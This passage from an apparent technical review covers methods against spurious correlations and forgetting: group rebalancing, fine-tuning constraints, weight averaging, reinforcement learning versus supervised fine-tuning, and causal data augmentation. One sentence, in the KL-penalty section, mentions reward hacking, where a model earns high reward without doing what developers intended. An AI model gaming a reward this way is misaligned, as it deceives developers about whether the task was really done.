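These are large positive interactions. A restrained model can't fit every training example, and under ordinary training it gets the lowest average loss by misclassifying the smallest groups. On Waterbirds, its accuracy on the worst group's training pictures was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% when group DRO set the weights. Anyone who had tested the two fixes separately on the image datasets would have rejected the penalty.

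A further correction allows for overfitting in small groups by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group. With C set to 2, the best value on Waterbirds, it adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the largest group, which has 3,498 pictures. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

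Sampling every group equally often, without adjusting to the losses, is simpler than group DRO and worked nearly as well on Waterbirds. But it failed on MultiNLI. With all methods tuned more thoroughly, it scored 64.8% on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids labelling the whole training set. It first trains a model briefly in the ordinary way and lists every training example that model gets wrong. It then trains a new model on data in which each listed example appears many times. The method works if the first model learns the easy cue early, because its mistakes will then include most of the examples that contradict the cue.

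On Waterbirds, the list included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. They made up 19.1% of the list, about 16 times their share of the training data. When Liu and colleagues replaced every listed picture with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. So the method depends on the mix of groups on the list, and hardly at all on which pictures represent each group. Across four image and text datasets, it closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

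Some group labels are still needed to choose how long the first round of training lasts and how often the listed examples appear. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings to maximize average accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 62.5%. A validation set of 119 pictures with group labels was enough to choose the settings well.

Kirichenko and colleagues change much less of the model. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains the model as usual, then freezes every layer except the last. It runs a small held-out set, with equal numbers of examples from each group, through the frozen layers and uses logistic regression to fit a new last layer to the resulting features. For a large ImageNet model, this fitting takes minutes on one GPU.

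Retraining the last layer works when the earlier layers have already learned the right features. The Waterbirds model that scored 38.4% on its worst group reached 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. It could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Other networks can discard an important feature before the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They improved worst-group accuracy by fitting the new classifier to features selected from all the layers.

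Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, retested all three methods on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet:

| Method | Group labels it needs | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.1% | 44.8% |
| Group DRO | Every training example | 86.3% | 87.6% |
| Just Train Twice | A validation set | 80.6% | 49.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | 92.2% | 89.9% |

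The method that needed the least compute did best. Just Train Twice did far worse on CelebA than the 81.1% originally reported. Alavi used one optimiser for every method and always kept the final model from training. Just Train Twice is very sensitive to such settings, so they may explain the difference.

### Pretraining and rebalancing together

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) said it was still unclear how to deal with false cues when a developer pretrains a model and then fine-tunes it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried to answer this directly with their satellite-image experiment. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and models tend to do worse on regions with few training images. A good model has to cope with both unfamiliar later images and an imbalance among regions. They measured accuracy on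 the region where a model did worst.

Starting from CLIP and retraining the last layer each gave some effective robustness compared with training from scratch, and combining them gave more than either alone. The researchers then listed the test images that each fix corrected, meaning images that, across 64 training runs, the baseline model often got wrong and the fixed model often got right. The two lists had little overlap, and the combination corrected most of the images on each list.

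If two fixes correct mostly different images, and combining them keeps every correction, the corrections nearly add up. For example, if one fix corrects 100 images, another corrects 80, and 10 of those images are the same, the combination corrects 170, which is 10 short of the sum. But these counts leave out images that a fix newly gets wrong, so the gains in accuracy may not add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also retrained the last layer on validation images from outside the training distribution, so that fix may have partly adapted the model to new conditions as well as balancing the regions.

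In a second experiment, every test picture had both problems. The researchers gave 80% of the training pictures a tint specific to their class, then tested on randomly tinted pictures with a black border. Combining pretraining with training on random tints gave the highest accuracy on the test pictures but not the highest effective robustness. The lists of corrections overlapped more than they did for the satellite images.

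Alavi's results suggest that the success of last-layer retraining may depend on pretraining. On a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, retraining only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 on edited pictures gave 95.7% worst-group accuracy, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. On a cat-and-dog task with a network trained from scratch, last-layer retraining gave only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. Alavi's explanation is that the second network never learned to represent the animals themselves. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks differ as well as the networks.

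Pretraining can also reduce the amount of balanced data a developer needs. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs of women, used an image-editing model to switch each woman's hair between blond and not blond, and kept both versions, so the two classes differed only in hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 pictures was accurate and had much higher effective robustness than CLIP fine-tuned on CelebA's full training set of more than 160,000 pictures. Models trained from scratch needed many more edited pictures to reach similar accuracy. The pretrained model also generalized better than these models to men, who did not appear in the edited pictures.

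Some of this advantage may come from preserving more of CLIP's original accuracy. Jiang and colleagues found that CLIP does well on CelebA's worst group until ordinary prompt training on the biased data lowers its accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, and a short run on 64 pictures may have changed it less than a run on the whole biased dataset did. Testing CLIP before fine-tuning would help separate this effect from the benefit of balanced data.

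### Several false cues at once

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one known false cue, which makes rebalancing look easier than it is. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each picture shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both mismatch it in only 0.25% of the pictures.

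Li and colleagues gave group DRO labels for one cue, for the other, or for both. They published the results as gaps from ordinary accuracy, which convert to these accuracies:

| Labels given to group DRO | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
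| Both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Correcting for either the background or the object made the model more dependent on the other. The two corrections conflict on some pictures and reinforce each other on others. When only the object is misleading, using object labels gains 8.8 points, but adding background labels removes 7.2 of them. When both are misleading, the corrections gain 11.1 and 12.4 points separately and 46.8 together, which is 23.3 more than the sum of the separate gains.

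Just Train Twice had the same trouble without any labels. After one pass through the data, the first model's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time, so its mistakes exposed the background cue, and the second model depended more on the object. After two passes, the first model relied more on the object and less on the background, and the second model became vulnerable to the background instead.

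Alavi explains the pattern with a simple linear model in which every cue has a strength. If a cue agrees with the label in a share u of the training examples, its strength is ln(u/(1 − u)). The model gets an example right when the cues pointing to the correct label are stronger in total than those pointing away from it, and a complete fix sets a cue's strength to zero. Suppose the car itself has strength 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5. Positive totals are correct:

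| Cues removed | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Background | +2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Object | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 | +1 |

When only the object misleads, the background helps the model reach the right answer, so removing the background changes the total from +1.5 to −0.5. The lowest total in the table still rises with each cue removed. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it lowers accuracy for particular groups. Two cues that are each right 95% of the time have a combined strength of about 5.9, so the car itself would have to indicate the right label more than 99.7% of the time to outweigh them.

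The pattern held on real photographs. With the pretrained ResNet-50 on the watermarked Waterbirds, removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after removing the background cue, to 85.8% after removing the watermark cue, and to 98.2% after removing both. The joint gain is 14.5 points smaller than the sum of the separate gains, mostly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If each fix removed the same share of errors whether or not the other was applied, the joint score would be 97.2%, slightly below the actual one. CLIP's average results also moved in the predicted directions, with both full fine-tuning and linear probing.

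Li and colleagues avoided the trade-off on UrbanCars by training a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, plus a small classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. Accuracy was 94.6% when only the background was misleading, 94.0% when only the object was, and 90.8% when both were. Their method needs no group labels, but someone still has to know which cues to alter.

Pretraining can itself introduce false cues. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet pictures of cardboard boxes carry a Chinese watermark. When they put a similar watermark on every test picture, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. A large CLIP model lost only about 4 points, but it too predicted "cardboard box" more often. The researchers also found the same kind of watermark in web data used to pretrain CLIP models.

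Larger models aren't reliably more accurate on their worst group. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models without fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the number of weights and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on CelebA's worst group and 0.05 on UrbanCars' worst group. For the amount of pretraining data, the correlations were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41. When only model size varied, larger models scored 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars' worst group on average, but accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so size seems to have no consistent effect.

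The choice of pretraining data may matter more. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the UrbanCars worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, although the two sets of models also differ in other ways. These models were not fine-tuned, so any false cues came from pretraining, and the result is compatible with the rule that pretraining doesn't cure a biased fine-tuning set.

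Researchers know less about how false cues influence one another in language models. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a 2024 survey of models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt, lists this as a topic for future research.

It is also uncertain whether a model that has unlearned some false cues will resist others. Alavi trained a small network from scratch on pictures with eight false cues and removed four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Yang and colleagues got a more hopeful result with large vision-language models. Fine-tuning on synthetic pictures in which some false cues no longer held also improved answers about cues absent from the fine-tuning data, but somewhat lowered overall performance.

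## Fine-tuning that stays close to the pretrained model

Fine-tuning a model for one task often makes it worse at others. Teterwak and colleagues saw this with CLIP, and the fix that helped most in their test, MIRO, limited how much the features could change. Many other methods also keep the model close to its starting point by constraining its weights, features, output probabilities or training loss. Their benefits mostly overlap, as one would expect from methods that all protect the same pretrained knowledge.

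### How a new output layer distorts good features

To fine-tune an image model for new classes, a developer usually has to replace its output layer, which turns the model's features into class scores. The new layer typically starts with random weights. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue that this damages the layers below. While the output layer is still wrong, training also changes the features to make up for its errors, mainly along the feature directions that appear in the fine-tuning data. The output layer ends up suited to the changed features and gives wrong scores for inputs that depend on the other directions, which have changed less.

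The proof concerns a network with two linear layers. In a small example, the model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are pretrained feature weights and v is the output layer. The correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the pretrained values b₁ = b₂ = 1 are ideal and the model only needs v = 2. But x₂ is 0 in every fine-tuning example, so b₂ gets no training signal. If v starts at 0, training in very small steps raises v and b₁ together, keeping v² − b₁² constant, until their product is 2.

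| Method | v | b₁ | b₂ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train everything from v = 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Train v first, then everything | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The correct answer is 2 for both inputs. Full fine-tuning gets the familiar input right and the unfamiliar one wrong, even though b₂ stayed at its ideal value. In the single-layer model of the previous section, an unchanged weight remained as useful as before, but here b₂ becomes less useful because v has settled at a value that suits the new b₁.

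Training v first avoids the problem, because once v is 2 the error is zero and the second stage has nothing to correct. Kumar and colleagues recommend the same approach for real networks, with linear probing first and then full fine-tuning. They tested it with CLIP and other pretrained image models on ten distribution shifts.

| Method | Average accuracy on target data | Average accuracy on shifted data |
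|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were ImageNetV2 and a similar remake of another test set, where the shifted pictures closely resemble the target data. Linear probing's advantage also depends on good pretrained features. When the researchers used an older pretrained model with worse features to classify animals, full fine-tuning did better on both the target data (96% against 92%) and the shifted data (71% against 66%). Full fine-tuning with early stopping still did worse than the two-stage method, averaging 61.3% even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate.

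Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved. In one dataset, the training pictures of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the shifted pictures show brown bears and polar bears. Full fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for the target pictures and 0.0167 for the shifted ones. The theory predicts that features move more for the target pictures, but the difference here is small. The two-stage method moved both sets of features nearly 20 times less. The measurements therefore give stronger support to the claim that a bad output layer causes drift than to the account of where the drift occurs.

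A bad output layer can't be the only cause, either. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started with a ready-made output layer built from CLIP's class captions. Full fine-tuning still lowered a large CLIP model's average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet from 73.4% to 68.6%, while raising ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2%. They also found that ImageNet accuracy doesn't reliably predict this loss. With a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points, but accuracies on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points.

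### Limits on the weights and the outputs

The most direct constraint is a penalty on distance from the starting weights θ₀, known as L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"):

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The double bars denote straight-line distance. If training has moved one weight by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the penalty is λ × 0.25. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on the animal pictures, this kind of penalty raised accuracy on shifted data from 77.7% to 80.0%, compared with 82.6% for the two-stage method. They got 80.4% by giving the output layer a learning rate ten times that of the other layers, so that it improved before the features had moved far.

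L2-SP counts every weight equally, although a small change to one weight may alter many answers and a large change to another may alter none. A penalty on the outputs avoids this. For a language model that gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y|x), when the original model gave it π₀(y|x), the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The sum runs over possible answers, and the developer averages it over prompts and multiplies the average by a chosen strength β. Suppose the original model assigns two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the fine-tuned model assigns them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. The divergence is zero only if fine-tuning leaves the probabilities unchanged.

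In reinforcement learning, developers usually have the model write an answer, then subtract β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] from its reward, because nobody can list every answer a language model might give. The log ratio equals the divergence when averaged over many answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, note that developers adopted this penalty to keep training stable and to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. The penalty also turned out to reduce forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

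Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the form of the change instead of its size. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

A W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ permanently, so LoRA, unlike an adapter, needs no extra computation when the model runs.

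When a list of numbers h enters the layer, fine-tuning changes the output by B(Ah). The matrix A reduces h to eight numbers, and if all eight are zero, the output for h is the same as before fine-tuning. The inputs that matter for older tasks may not be among those protected this way. There is also no set limit on how large the product BA can grow during training.

Evidence is mixed on whether small or low-rank updates prevent forgetting. In their paper on distorted features, Kumar and colleagues cite several studies in which training only a small part of a model gave better accuracy under shift. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that every training method they compared made full-rank changes to the weights, even though the methods forgot very different amounts, so rank can't explain that difference. A comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning should match their performance on the new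 task, because a model that has learned less will often forget less. For example, side-tuning, which freezes the pretrained model and trains a second network beside it, raised accuracy on shifted data to 81.0% in the animal experiment, but its target accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 97.1% for full fine-tuning.

### Keeping the pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP replaces the loss that matched pictures with captions by a standard classification loss. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, kept the original loss and turned each class label into a caption such as "a photo of a dog". For picture i in a batch, the loss is

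−log [exp(f(xᵢ) · g(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(xᵢ) · g(tⱼ))]

where f(xᵢ) is the picture's list of numbers, g(tⱼ) is the list for caption j, and the dot measures how similar two lists are. A matching term compares each caption with every picture. Training updates both the picture and the text parts of CLIP, whereas ordinary fine-tuning updates only the picture part.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method, called FLYP, raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.6% on ImageNet and from 54.8% to 60.2% on average across five shifted versions of it. FLYP also helped when labelled data were scarce. With 32 examples per class, it raised accuracy from 63.4% to 68.0% on judging whether a sentence shown as a picture expresses a positive or negative opinion.

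Goyal and colleagues tested which part of the method was responsible for its gains. On wildlife photographs, switching to the classification loss while still updating both parts of CLIP lowered scores by 2 points on target data and 0.6 on shifted data. Freezing the text part lowered them by 2.5 and 1.3 points. The researchers also tried to correct an apparent flaw in the loss. If a batch contains two dogs, the loss pushes each dog's image away from the other's caption, even though that caption is correct. Removing these terms lowered accuracy on tissue slides by 1.3 points. The researchers conclude that the gains come from matching pretraining exactly, but they say nobody understands why.

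### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues let fine-tuning drift and repaired the damage afterwards, with a method they called WiSE-FT. They averaged each original weight with its fine-tuned value:

θ_average = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is between 0 and 1. The developer needs to train only one model and can try many values of α.

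Averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models can produce a model that does better than either. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, which is 0 before fine-tuning and 1 after. Its error is (θ − 0.8)² on new target data and (θ − 0.3)² on shifted data. Fine-tuning goes past 0.8 because it fits the training examples, which differ a little from new ones.

| α | Error on target data | Error on shifted data |
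|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 0.04 | 0.49 |

In this example, the model with α at 0.5 beats both the original and the fine-tuned model on shifted data, and with α at 0.7 it beats both on target data. The large CLIP model did even better, scoring 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted versions with α at 0.5, which beat both models on each measure.

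The example works because each error curve has a single valley between the two endpoints. Two networks trained from separate random starts usually lie in different valleys, and averaging across valleys can fail even when the networks compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units that computes max(0, u₁x) + max(0, u₂x) outputs the absolute value of x when u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, and also when those two weights are swapped. Averaging the two settings gives u₁ = u₂ = 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier work in which averages of separately trained networks did no better than random guessing. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually stay in one valley, so averaging them tends to work.

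A high learning rate can push a model out of that valley. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, encountered this when they averaged many fine-tuned models with one another, leaving out the original. Their "greedy soup" guards against bad ingredients. It starts with the model that has the best validation accuracy, tries adding the others in order, and keeps each one only if the average's validation accuracy doesn't fall. From 72 fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP model, they got these results:

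| Model | ImageNet | Average over five shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Average of all 72 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| All 72 run separately, outputs averaged | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The greedy soup performed nearly as well as combining the outputs of 72 models, but it takes only as much compute to run as one model. On a much larger model, the gain over the best single fine-tuned model was only 0.16 points on ImageNet and 0.34 on the shifted versions of ImageNet, though that single model already scored 90.78% on ImageNet. Developers can still average outputs when they can't average weights, but they then have to run every model. Corso and colleagues describe a pair of very differently trained models, with ImageNet accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5%, whose combination improved accuracy by 7%.

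### Weight averaging on top of the other methods

Goyal and colleagues tested each fine-tuning method with and without weight averaging, which gives the four scores needed to calculate an interaction. Ordinary fine-tuning had a mean accuracy of 54.8% on the five shifted versions of ImageNet, and weight averaging alone added 6.5 points.

| Method | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain from both | Interaction |
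|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.8% | 61.3% | – | – |
| Distance penalty (L2-SP) | 57.9% | 58.9% | 4.1 | −5.5 |
| Output layer first | 60.5% | 61.8% | 7.0 | −5.2 |
| Pretraining loss (FLYP) | 60.2% | 63.2% | 8.4 | −3.5 |

Training the output layer first adds 5.7 points on its own but only 0.5 on top of weight averaging. Keeping the pretraining loss adds 1.9 points on top of averaging, the most of the three. Adding the distance penalty to averaging lowers the score by 2.4 points. The margins of error are about 0.1 points per score, so none of these interactions is noise.

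Part of that conflict may come from how the researchers chose α. They used the value with the best accuracy on ordinary validation data, which may not work best on shifted data. But the combination was also slightly less accurate on ImageNet itself, at 82.2% compared with 82.5% for averaging alone.

The choice of α may also explain a disagreement about satellite images. Wortsman and colleagues gained 3.5 points under shift by averaging with α fixed at 0.5, but Goyal and colleagues saw no gain from averaging with any of the older methods. In Goyal and colleagues' test, the original CLIP model scored only 20.4% on the target data, compared with 68.5% after fine-tuning. If validation accuracy is highest with none of the original model in the mix, choosing α by validation accuracy means not averaging at all. The two groups also used different CLIP models, so this is only a likely explanation.

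On wildlife photographs, averaging added 1.5 points to FLYP's score and nothing to that of ordinary fine-tuning, an apparent positive interaction. But FLYP's scores with and without averaging each had a margin of error of 1.2 points, so the interaction may not be real. Combining losses was less successful than combining a loss with averaging. When Goyal and colleagues added the ordinary classification loss to the pretraining loss, the averaged model became worse.

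### Moving every feature together

*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new constraint, DiVE, and uses these methods as baselines. DiVE lets the features move but tries to move them all by the same amount. If CLIP represents two pictures as lists of numbers a and b, and fine-tuning adds the same list m to both, the difference between them is still a − b, so the pictures keep their relation to each other.

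DiVE keeps FLYP's loss for the target data and adds a reference collection of about three million captioned pictures. For each reference picture it calculates a difference vector u, the fine-tuned list minus the original one, and for the picture's caption it calculates v in the same way. With m as a running average of all these vectors, the extra penalties, averaged over the reference pairs, are

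‖u − m‖² + ‖v − m‖² and ‖u − v‖²

The left-hand penalty pulls every vector towards the common average, and the right-hand one keeps each picture aligned with its caption. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet and also tested it on ten unrelated datasets, such as those of flowers, aircraft and satellite images.

| Method | ImageNet | Five shifted versions | Ten other datasets |
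|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.9% | 35.7% |
| Output layer first | 81.7% | 60.3% | 51.0% |
| FLYP | 82.2% | 59.5% | 49.5% |
| FLYP with weight averaging | 82.5% | 62.3% | 57.3% |
| DiVE | 82.5% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| DiVE with weight averaging | 82.6% | 63.5% | 64.6% |

The last column shows damage that does not appear on the shifted versions of ImageNet. FLYP looks robust on sketches of ImageNet objects, but it loses 16.5 points on unrelated tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on flowers from 71.0% to 16.0%, while DiVE reduced it only to 66.0%.

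Starting from FLYP, weight averaging gains 2.8 points on the shifted versions, DiVE's penalties gain 3.7, and both together gain 4.0, an interaction of −2.5. On the ten other datasets the interaction is −6.9. Averaging still helps a little, but DiVE has already recovered most of what averaging would. DiVE's two penalties overlap even more, gaining 13.4 and 13.2 points separately on the other datasets and 14.2 together. Either one alone gives nearly the whole benefit, although Suzuki and colleagues call them complementary.

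Letting the picture features move together also worked better than penalising any movement, as the older method SnD does. SnD scored 60.7% on the shifted versions and 54.4% on the other datasets. A stronger SnD penalty preserved more of the other abilities but severely reduced ImageNet accuracy. DiVE needs more computation because every step also processes reference pictures. Memory use rose from about 117,000 to 321,000 mebibytes, and training time per pass through ImageNet rose from 36 to 59 minutes.

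Some movement away from the pretrained model can help even on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) tested CLIP-type models repeatedly during training instead of only at the end. In one test, the model had to match photographs of birds to descriptions that gave their features but not their species' names. A model fine-tuned on one set of bird species at first improved at this on other species, then got worse. With the researchers' own training method, the score on other species peaked at around epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the score for naming the target species peaked at epoch 60.

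Models that moved further between those two points tended to lose more on unseen species. A developer who chooses the final version by target accuracy alone can therefore discard an ability that fine-tuning had added. To find the earlier peak, the developer needs test data for that ability.

### Forgetting in language models

Language models can forget too, including their safety training. Shenfeld and colleagues compared two ways to teach a model something new. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers from an outside source, while reinforcement learning lets it write its own answers and rewards the correct ones. They trained a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction-following and coding.

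Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can both trade new learning against forgetting, so the study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them. The gap was largest in mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern. The reward depended only on success, with no KL penalty.

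Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to what the model already does. Suppose a question has a wrong answer, A, and two right ones, B and C, to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. All three of the following targets are always correct:

| Training target | A | B | C | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own right answers, in their original proportions | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
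| Outside answers, always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Outside answers, always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

No target that is always correct can have a divergence from the pretrained model below 0.92. Rewarding the model's own correct answers moves it towards that minimum, while training it on outside answers can move it any distance away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a basic form of reinforcement learning reaches the closest correct solution, under simplifying assumptions that large networks don't strictly satisfy.

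To test the explanation, they built a small task in which a network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4, so many different solutions were perfect. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. The KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it, which may help explain why L2-SP is a rather weak constraint. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

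The strongest evidence came from changing the answers used in supervised fine-tuning. On the digit task, the researchers found the set of perfect labels closest to the original model's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends mainly on how far the answers are from the model's own, and the training algorithm matters mostly because it determines which answers the model learns from.

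Other researchers proposed a rival explanation in 2025, that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it teaches a model to avoid wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the science questions. Models trained with a version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers still forgot little, while models trained on both right and wrong answers from outside sources forgot about as much as those trained with supervised fine-tuning. These results favour Shenfeld and colleagues' own explanation, at least on that task.

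The proof concerns KL(π‖π₀), the direction in the table, but forgetting was best predicted by KL(π₀‖π), which grows very large when the new model almost never gives an answer that the original often gave. On the digit task, KL(π‖π₀) did almost as well, accounting for 93% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a large divergence on a new task should damage old abilities, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

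Weight averaging can also prepare a language model for reinforcement learning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages an early and a late version from the same run of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems. The early version gives more varied answers, and the late one is more often right on its first attempt. Reinforcement learning reached higher first-attempt accuracy with less data when it started from the average than when it started from either version. The two steps work well in sequence for reasoning, but the comparison doesn't measure forgetting, so it can't show whether their protection of older abilities adds up.

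## Data augmentation that breaks false cues

Keeping a model close to its pretrained weights preserves its pretrained capabilities but doesn't remove false cues from the fine-tuning data. Rebalancing counters these cues by giving more weight to examples that contradict them, but a dataset may have only a few dozen such examples. Augmentation can create more by changing the cue in existing examples while keeping their labels.

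### An experiment on the training data

In their survey, Liu and colleagues compare augmentation to a randomised controlled trial. A medical trial assigns the drug at random, so the patients who get it don't differ systematically from those who don't. Augmentation can likewise assign backgrounds to animals at random.

The "before" columns below are the actual counts in the Waterbirds training set, where 26% of the pictures have a water background. For the "after" columns, suppose a developer cuts out every bird and pastes it onto a new background, with a 26% chance of water for every bird.

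| | Water, before | Land, before | Water, after | Land, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 | 288 | 825 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 | 953 | 2,729 |
| Share that are waterbirds | 85% | 2% | 23% | 23% |

Before the augmentation, a model can guess "waterbird" whenever the background is water and be right 85% of the time. Afterwards, the background gives no information about the type of bird, so only the bird's appearance helps the model classify it.

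The general argument takes three steps. Let c be the true feature (the bird), b the background, x the picture and y the label. In the original data, the pictures of a given bird are a mixture over backgrounds:

P(x|c) = Σ P(b|c) P(x|c, b)

The false cue comes from P(b|c). For waterbirds, the probability of water is 95%. Drawing backgrounds by lot replaces P(b|c) with P(b), which is the same for every bird:

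P′(x|c) = Σ P(b) P(x|c, b) = P(x|do(c))

The notation do(c) means that someone sets the bird directly, without affecting the background. The best prediction a model can learn from the new data is then

P′(y|x) = Σ P(c) P(x|do(c)) P(y|c) / Σ P(c) P(x|do(c))

where both sums run over the kinds of bird. The old link between bird and background, P(b|c), no longer appears. In training, the developer minimises the average loss over the altered copies:

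minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ E_b[ℓ(f(x_b; θ), y)]

Here x_b is image x with background b, and E_b is the average over random backgrounds. Adversarial training replaces this average with the worst case.

The derivation assumes that the label depends only on c and that P(x|c, b) stays the same, so an altered picture must look like a real picture of that bird in that place. An alteration can violate this by damaging the true feature, as when a colour change hides the plumage that identifies a species. It can also leave traces such as cut-out edges, which would become a new cue for "waterbird" if the developer moved only the waterbirds.

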